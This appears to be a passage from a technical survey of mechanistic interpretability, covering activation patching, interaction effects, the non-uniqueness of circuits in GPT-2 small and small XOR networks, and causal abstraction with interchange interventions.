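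Some effects remain unidentified even when the unobserved causes of different variables are independent. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, gave the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so we need to know whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT, for the direct path, and without AZT, for the path through the antibiotics. They called a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. They proved that when there is such a variable, even complete results from every possible experiment on the population do not in general identify the effect.

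Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that a transformer such as GPT-2 creates this situation around every component. The residual stream that a head reads from also continues past the head to later layers, and the other heads in the same layer write to it too. Isolating the effect that passes through the head requires the stream to hold clean values where the head reads it and corrupted values where it goes past. The researchers see this as a reason to suspect that patching may fail to isolate a component's contribution.

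The recanting witness is less of a problem in a network than in a clinic because researchers can rerun the same prompts. They can save a head's output from the clean run and insert it into the corrupted run, so the clean prompt affects the result only through the head and the corrupted prompt affects it through every other path. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising computes exactly the path-specific effect that Avin and colleagues defined. Both indirect effects are therefore identified for any pair of prompts. But they are different quantities, and further runs can't show which of them is *the* effect of the head.

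### How large the interaction can be

Avin and colleagues noted an exception for linear models, whose effects can be identified despite a recanting witness. Linearity also removes the interaction in a network. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses M. Both feed into the residual stream, and the later layers compute the score from the stream by some function Ψ. In the four runs that define INT, the stream's values are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

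The noising effect is the change in Ψ along the side where the bypass is clean, and the denoising effect is the change along the opposite side. These changes can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes somewhere in between, so the interaction is a matter of curvature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

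|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · κ

where κ is the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram. We can check this on the gates by extending them to smooth functions. AND becomes m·b, whose mixed second derivative is 1, and OR becomes m + b − m·b, whose mixed second derivative is −1. Both changes have length 1, so the formula gives interactions of 1 and −1, which match the table and reach the bound exactly.

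The bound explains when the two directions should agree. The interaction must be small if the two prompts produce similar activations, and it is zero if the later layers are linear over the relevant range. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound is less useful as a practical estimate, because finding the greatest curvature is much harder than computing INT directly from the four runs.

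### How far the rankings diverge

Researchers often use patching to rank components and then keep the highest-ranked ones as a candidate circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in several models by patching in each direction, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
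|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | Changes one word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Swaps the names | 0.919 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Uses three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 medium | Uses three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Changes the starting year | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | Changes the starting year | 0.10 |

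(In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending has to be later than 32.)

Agreement is closest when the prompts are most alike, as expected from the bound. The two results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small differ only in the corrupted prompts used, so the interaction can't depend on the circuit alone.

Using very similar prompts avoids the problem but changes which effect patching measures. Swapping the names, for example, still leaves one name repeated, so it does little to expose heads that detect repetition. These include *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. Noising ranks the induction head L5H5 (head 5 of layer 5, counting from zero) second of 144 heads with three unrelated names, but with swapped names it ranks none of the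 circuit's four induction heads in the top 26.

Some benchmarks contain almost no interaction. Tracr compiles a short hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers test circuit-finding methods on these networks because they already know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. A method can therefore do well on these programs without being able to handle the interactions in a trained language model.

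### Name movers and their backups

The best-known heads that single-component patching misses are in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads together, other heads partly compensated. They labelled eight of these *backup name mover heads*, though they found that only four behaved much like name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate. They add that the backup usually compensates only partly, for about 70% of the lost effect in one earlier study, so ablating the main head has a visible but misleadingly small effect.

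Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all the heads in this circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. They patched in outputs from individual prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages. No prompt produces the average output, so there is no corresponding corrupted run and no pure indirect effect to compute.

| Head | Role | Noising effect (rank) | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction |
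|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

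The most striking case is the name mover L9H6, which ranks as the second most helpful head in the network under denoising but among the three most harmful under noising. It ranks as harmful under noising because corrupting its output raises the score by 0.47.

The choice of corrupted prompt explains much of this pattern. The corrupted version of a sentence about Mary and John mentions three other people, so in a corrupted run only a head that writes "Mary" or "John" directly into the residual stream, as a name mover's clean output does, can do much to change the gap between them. A duplicate token head's clean output signals that a name has appeared before, but this does little to help later heads produce "Mary" or "John" when the sentence contains neither. Denoising therefore finds the heads at the end of the process and misses the earlier heads they depend on.

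Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the backup heads' low ranks under noising to their negative interaction (INT). The four backup heads that behave like name movers all have negative INT, and their ranks fall from between 4 and 12 under denoising to between 15 and 128 under noising. However, INT compares a head with the entire rest of the network, so a negative value doesn't show which component, if any, the head is backing up.

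A more direct test is to ablate the three name movers first and see whether the head's noising effect grows. It barely changes for three of the four, including L10H10, but it grows for some of the other backup heads. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The effect of L10H7, a *negative* name mover that normally pushes the score towards the wrong name, changes even more, from −1.25 to 0.27. By this measure, L10H7 compensates for the loss of the name movers more than any of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups.

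### Patching several components together

Claims about circuits are claims about groups of components, and the effect of a group need not be the sum of its members' effects. If we noise two components A and B together, the score falls by

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where the last term is their *cross-interaction*. It is positive if each component matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup, and negative if each matters less, as when one supplies the other's input. (The signs are the reverse of those for INT: redundancy makes INT negative and the cross-interaction positive.) For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the total also includes a term for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms.

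Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clear case of redundancy among the MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Redundancy seems to be stronger among the name movers and their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all eleven of these heads together changed the output by 1.30, while their separate effects add up to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect.

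The separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes ablating five induction heads and, separately, the rest of the larger group they belong to. In four of the models it covers, the two effects added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

Researchers can sometimes test every combination of components in a small set. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the indirect object circuit and finds that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 have little effect alone but contribute in pairs. However, L4H11 ranks seventh in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising experiment, so its effect isn't hidden in every set-up.

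Ablating all 26 heads in the circuit lowers the gap between the two names' logits by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the network lowers it by only 3.68. This is because the effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, they widen the gap, and ablating them lowers it by 1.44. Once the circuit has been ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the gap by 1.08. A standard test of faithfulness, which ablates everything outside the circuit, would detect only their effect when the circuit is intact.

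### Choosing an estimand

Noising and denoising are only two of many ways to define a component's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of the indirect effect through one mediator when there are only two mediators. In GPT-2 small, we could noise a head after ablating any combination of the other 143 heads, which gives about 10⁴³ possible backgrounds. Ordinary noising uses the background in which all the other heads are intact. "The importance of the head" could refer to any of these effects.

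The interaction can be informative, so it should not be treated as an error to remove. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that in medicine it often corresponds to something real. In their simplified example of an interaction, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation leads to cancer only if the reflux continues, because otherwise it heals. Radiation can have a pure indirect effect by permanently damaging the gonads, which causes infertility even after the exposure ends. The difference matters to a doctor because removing the original cause helps in the first case but comes too late in the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the interaction in networks, where it shows how far a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

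The right effect to measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Noising shows whether the network relies on a head when everything else is working normally. Denoising shows whether a head's output is enough to restore the behaviour. Neither method tests whether the mixed states that patching creates resemble anything the network does on its own. Nor is either a safe guide to disabling a behaviour by removing heads, because other heads may compensate. That requires measuring the effect of removing the whole group together.

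Measuring single heads in both directions is practical. In GPT-2 small, noising each head in turn takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and denoising each takes another 144. Subtracting one effect from the other then gives the interactions. Researchers also have to decide which prompts to average over. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than its average. The average over 1,000 pairs is precise, but it may be a poor guide to what a head does on any particular prompt.

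## Does a behaviour single out one circuit?

Researchers use measurements like these to choose a circuit. They then usually test it by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour survives. If it does, they tend to call the result "the" circuit for the task, but the test identifies a circuit only if no other circuit passes it.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, we can test every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A circuit keeps some of the network's 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible circuits. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes.

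They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits as an arrangement of logic gates. Working layer by layer, they listed every way to divide a neuron's activations into one range for 0 and another for 1 so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on its inputs. When several gates fitted, the search branched. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, and those in which several neurons together represent one gate.

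They list all 24 interpretations of a circuit from another XOR network, and this example shows how such numbers arise. The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer, P and Q, and two in its second, R and S. The table compares two of the interpretations, which differ only in their readings of S and the output neuron.

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S, first reading | S, second reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
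| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S has a different activation in each of the three cases, so there are two places to put the cutoff between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. In the first reading, S copies P, and the output neuron ignores S and reverses R. In the second, S computes XOR, and the output neuron ignores R and copies S. Other readings differ only in what a gate would do with inputs that never occur together, such as P = 0 and Q = 1.

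These two readings predict different results if we change R and leave S alone, so an experiment could rule out at least one of them. The search couldn't do this because it checked interpretations only against ordinary runs, so part of the huge count is due to a weak test.

However, Méloux and colleagues also ran a search that did use interventions. They started from an algorithm, meaning a particular way to build XOR out of simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they gave a group of neurons the values it has on a different input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the two outputs. The share of such tests on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. They tried two algorithms on the first XOR network and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, not counting mappings nested inside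 others. Both algorithms had some. (The next section looks at this test more closely, including what happens when the mappings can be arbitrarily complicated.)

According to Méloux and colleagues, two explanations that differ in algorithm or location are incompatible only if they have the same goal and follow the same rules for simplifying the network. An account of a network's logic gates and an account of its overall strategy would be compatible, since they simplify the network in different ways.

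Even so, some of the interpretations they count differ only slightly. In the network with the 24 interpretations, 4 of the 56 XOR formulas they tried had perfect mappings. Two of these, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons for their intermediate steps and differ only in which activations they label 1 and which 0. But each formula could be mapped onto the network in more than one way. The step "A or B", for example, could be assigned to either of two neurons in the first layer.

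### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The larger circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

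Training networks to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network with more tasks has fewer parts to spare for each. A language model is much larger than these networks but also does far more, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

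Changes to training didn't remove the problem either. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Most worryingly, Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that passed the same tests even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

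Their largest example was a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow end section with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. They could search only the end section, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the full network when combined with the whole of the earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209.

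### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in the form that circuit researchers usually use, so nobody can test every subset. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for counterexamples to uniqueness. Their method finds one good circuit, then searches for another that is as different from it as possible.

The search gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e. The sigmoid function σ turns this into a score between 0 and 1, and the search keeps a connection if its score, after some random noise, is above a half. The network's own weights stay fixed. An optimiser adjusts the numbers to minimise

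L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

where each λ sets the weight of a term. The first term favours circuits that do the task and the second favours small ones. The third favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. The last term is the new one. If R is the set of connections already used and |E| is the number of connections in the network, then

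L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over every e in R

so it costs more to reuse an old connection than to use a new one.

Chen and colleagues test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with zeros, which is stricter than using average activations. They call a circuit that passes a *sheaf*. On the indirect object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either circuit. They describe this overlap as close to chance. It is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share, but it is still very small. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python documentation, they found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies above 91%.

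The two circuits share far more of their components than their connections. Each includes around 70% of the heads, MLPs and other nodes, and their overlap in nodes is 64%. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers they trained to predict steps in formal proofs. Circuits from two versions of a network shared many attention heads but few connections. Much of the overlap in heads disappeared when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Whether two circuits count as the same can therefore depend on minor details of the comparison.

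### Twenty circuits and a core

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the indirect object task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together, the circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits have no common core.

But if the 930 or so connections in each circuit had been chosen at random, the chance that even one connection would appear in all 20 circuits would be less than one in 10²⁶. The 11 connections also work as a circuit on their own, with an accuracy above 90%. Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of just three connections from these 11, and it gets 86.7% of the sentences right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the attention head L10H7, then to the output.

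Removing any one of these three connections leaves the full network's accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is puzzling because, once the head's connection to the output is gone, cutting its input as well can matter only through the few components that come after the head. The circuits for the whole task also depend on the three connections. Without them, the circuits' average accuracy falls to 52.3%, and a search that was not allowed to use them found no circuit above 80%.

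Chen and colleagues still conclude that no component is indispensable, because they found circuits without these connections after dividing the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. This evidence is weak because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit for one group could get every answer right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

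### Did the search build the circuits?

A search like this may assemble a working circuit out of parts that the network normally uses in some other way. It can't change any weights, but it has a lot of freedom in choosing which connections to keep. Specifying 1,000 out of 32,500 connections takes about 6,400 bits, as much as 800 characters of plain text, which is enough for a small program.

The three-connection circuit looks like a case of this. It relies on L10H7, the negative name mover from the previous section, which pushes the model towards the *wrong* name when the whole network is running. In the small circuit, the head has lost the inputs that determine where it attends, so it should attend equally to every token so far. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, the name that occurs twice loses twice as much, and the right name ends up with the higher score. This explanation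 is only a guess.

In one of several checks that bear on the objection, Chen and colleagues removed each of the two large circuits separately from the full network. Accuracy fell to about 46% in each case, roughly what guessing would give. This suggests that the network needs both circuits, but the search was designed to find circuits with this property, so the result isn't an independent test.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the indirect object experiment without the overlap penalty and with other search methods. Edge Pruning also optimises which connections to keep, while ACDC goes through the connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. They got different results from ACDC by changing only the order in which it processed the heads within each layer.

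| Search | Average number of connections | Average accuracy | In every circuit | In at least one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, with overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |
| Their method, no overlap penalty | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Edge Pruning, judged on the task | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, judged on the full output | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 787 |
| ACDC, replacing with zeros | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 | 6,951 |
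| ACDC, replacing with corrupted values | 353 | 90.8% | 174 | 608 |

So the variety doesn't come only from the overlap penalty or from optimising a mask. A similar pattern appeared in a second language model, Pythia-160M, though its circuits for indirect objects were only about 80% accurate.

In the two Edge Pruning rows, if a circuit only has to do the task, few connections appear every time, but nearly half of an average circuit's connections do if it has to reproduce the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification" may be ambiguous partly because choosing between two names is an easy standard to meet.

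None of these checks shows that the network uses each circuit in its normal operation, as Chen and colleagues say it does. A more direct control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search found good circuits there too, its success in GPT-2 small would be weak evidence of what GPT-2 small has learned. Chen and colleagues report no such control, which would be useful because Méloux and colleagues found explanations in untrained networks.

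### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for one behaviour. Their argument relies on *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Many components then write to the same limited space, and the outputs of different combinations may have nearly the same sum.

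In the formal version, keeping a connection e adds a fixed amount J_e(x) to the network's output on prompt x, so a circuit's effect is the sum over its connections. Suppose we round every sum to the nearest multiple of some small number δ. Only a limited number of rounded results are possible, so if there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must share one. With enough circuits per result, some two circuits with the same result will also have few connections in common. If the network's answer leads the alternatives by a wide enough margin, the small difference between their outputs won't change the answer.

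The argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, not that either agrees with the full network, which the theorem requires. It also assumes that the effects of connections are additive. That may be roughly true for small changes, but these circuits leave out 97% of the connections, and the interactions in the previous section show that additivity can fail badly in GPT-2 small.

The counting argument also weakens as prompts are added, because each prompt multiplies the number of possible combinations of results. The theorem uses a simplified picture in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable connections, and so 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each prompt had only two possible results, 156 prompts would allow enough combinations for every circuit to have a different one. The argument therefore makes it plausible that many circuits fit a short list of prompts, but doesn't guarantee it for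 a long list.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, studied a simple copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers used five conditions, drawing all the words in a prompt either from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of the four. Using ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

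Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. These results seemed to suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently. But in the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them, so even circuits for the same kind of input mostly differed.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from that band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point.

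The connections shared by most conditions were also enough to do the task. In the four larger models, those found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the full circuits and the strict core, which contains only the connections found in all five. In the largest model, the strict core alone had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Either the widely shared connections or those from a single band could make up most of the difference, so there seem to be several ways to complete the same circuit.

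The result depends on removing individual connections. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. With that method, the strict core in the largest model is 85 percentage points more accurate and looks almost complete.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. They replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. However, they made this comparison in the late layers where the swap worked best, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, and by then the stream may already hold the answer. The test shows that the models represent their answers in the same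 way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that they find those answers in the same way.

A negative result is convincing only if the method could have found a difference, so the researchers built a task that requires two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt tells a small transformer either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it has memorised. In six trained networks, they confirmed that disabling attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall, while disabling the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

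They found broadly similar results for subject-verb agreement, although the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger in that task. They did not test whether the models use the same connection differently at different positions in the prompt.

### When are two circuits two mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues' two circuits might still be one mechanism. Suppose a network chooses between two names by adding up points. Components a, b, c and d each give the right name one point, and component e takes two points away. The total is 4 − 2 = 2, so the network chooses the right name.

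The circuit {a, b} is enough on its own, since it also scores 2. It is necessary too, because removing it leaves 2 − 2 = 0, a tie, and the network's answer is then a guess. The same is true of {c, d}, which shares no connection with {a, b}. In all, six pairs of helpers pass both tests. But the network has only one mechanism, the vote among all five components.

The actual circuits behave similarly. When Chen and colleagues remove the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain, but the network performs no better than chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect it to keep working. Either the 96 missing connections are crucial to it, or the rest of the network interferes with it. In both cases, a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence of what it does inside the network.

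Many different sets of connections can each be enough to do a task. Saying this of two sets is contradictory only if we also say that each is the one the network uses. To test whether there are two mechanisms, we need a case where they would behave differently. If each can do the whole job alone, the network should still do the task after losing either one, but not after losing both. If they handle different kinds of input, removing one should harm performance on some inputs but not others, as in the task with the cue. If no intervention in the agreed set distinguishes them, they are interventionally equivalent, and those interventions give us no reason to treat them as more than two descriptions of the same thing.

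Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a search might return different circuits. The search may be unstable, for instance giving different results when the sample of prompts changes. Many small circuits may meet the same standard. Or the model may contain several independent pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two in their own models, but say that testing the third would need further experiments that ablate several circuits.

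Overlap between circuits can't show whether a behaviour singles out one circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks overlapped so heavily that removing one damaged other tasks as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of individual neurons damaged its own task far more than any other, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

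## Do matching interventions single out one algorithm?

Another way to explain a network is to propose an algorithm and test whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. An alignment map pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. If the two respond alike to these paired interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Two algorithms passed this test in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, even with simple maps. Researchers now often train the map, and with a sufficiently complicated one, almost any network can pass the test for any algorithm that gives the right answers.

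### An interchange intervention by hand

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of symbols. A pair matches if its two symbols are the same. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. With 0 and 1 as the symbols, the answer is yes for 00 11 and for 01 10, but no for 00 10. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

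Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that carries out this algorithm. A simplified version, for inputs that are all 0 or 1, is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

The network outputs yes if y is 0. The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 when they differ, and it sets B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

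An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a *base* input but gives one variable the value it has on a *source* input. Here we give B₁ its source value by copying h₁ and h₂ from the source run.

| Run | Input | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 00 10 | 1, 0 | No | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No |
| Source | 10 11 | 0, 1 | No | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No |
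| Base with B₁ from source | | 0, 0 | Yes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both ordinary runs give no, but the algorithm predicts that the mixed run will give yes, and the network does output yes. The 16 possible inputs make 256 pairs of base and source. The network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy for B₁ is 100%. If we had copied only h₁, the two would have agreed on 168 pairs, or 66%. So the test can reject a wrong location when the map is fixed.

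### Learning a linear map

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds B₁ − B₂ and another holds B₁ + B₂. Copying either neuron's value from a source run would disturb both variables. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis is proportional to B₁ and the other to B₂, so we can change each variable separately. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the matching task, in which no groups of neurons fitted the algorithm but rotated axes did.

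*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation by training. Let h be the vector of activations in a layer and R an adjustable rotation matrix. The researcher decides in advance how many of the coordinates of z = Rh will stand for B₁. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and compute z for both.
2. Copy the coordinates for B₁ from the source's z into the base's z, giving z′.
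3. Rotate back to get h′ = Rᵀz′, put h′ into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R to make the answer that the algorithm predicts for this swap more probable.

The researcher keeps the network's own weights fixed and minimises −Σ log p(y\*), where y\* is the algorithm's answer for each swap and p(y\*) is the probability the network gives it. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

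The search therefore selects R only for producing the right outputs. If it succeeds, R may identify where the network stores B₁, or it may produce those outputs in some other way.

### Any algorithm, any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

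- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that produces it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
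- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they take on some input, possibly after other such interventions. These are the interventions researchers normally use.

We can see why the proof works from an example in which the algorithm has one intermediate variable and the layer has two neurons. Because every input has its own hidden state, we can define the map to send the state for input 17 to (17, 17), the state for input 42 to (42, 42), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the variable. It identifies the whole input, so we can always work out the variable's value from it.

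If we now take input 17 as the base and copy the variable from input 42, we get (42, 17). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can still choose which hidden state it corresponds to. We work out the algorithm's answer when its variable comes from input 42 and everything else comes from input 17, then choose an unused hidden state that makes the network give that answer. If a state produces an answer without a tie, so do all the states close enough to it. There are uncountably many of those, so an unused one is always available even after countably many swaps.

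For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. In every case, the map identifies both inputs, looks up the algorithm's answer, and supplies a state that makes the network output that answer. Under these assumptions, interventions with an unrestricted map can rule out only the algorithms that the network's ordinary answers already rule out, so all the algorithms for the task belong to one equivalence class.

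The assumption that hidden states keep inputs distinct is essential, and the hand-built network above violates it because inputs 00 00 and 11 11 both set all four hidden units to zero. An algorithm might store the first symbol itself and later compare it with the second. Copying the stored variable from 00 00 or from 11 11 should then lead to opposite answers, but the two copies are identical in the network, so no map can align this algorithm with that layer.

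Trained networks may discard much less. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs to a network trained on a version of the matching task and found no two with the same hidden state. They also proved that a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability one, assuming unlimited numerical precision.

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn such maps by training. For the non-linear maps they used reversible neural networks, which become more powerful with more layers. In the matching task, each symbol was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm above fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stores B₁ and B₂ there. With non-linear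 maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

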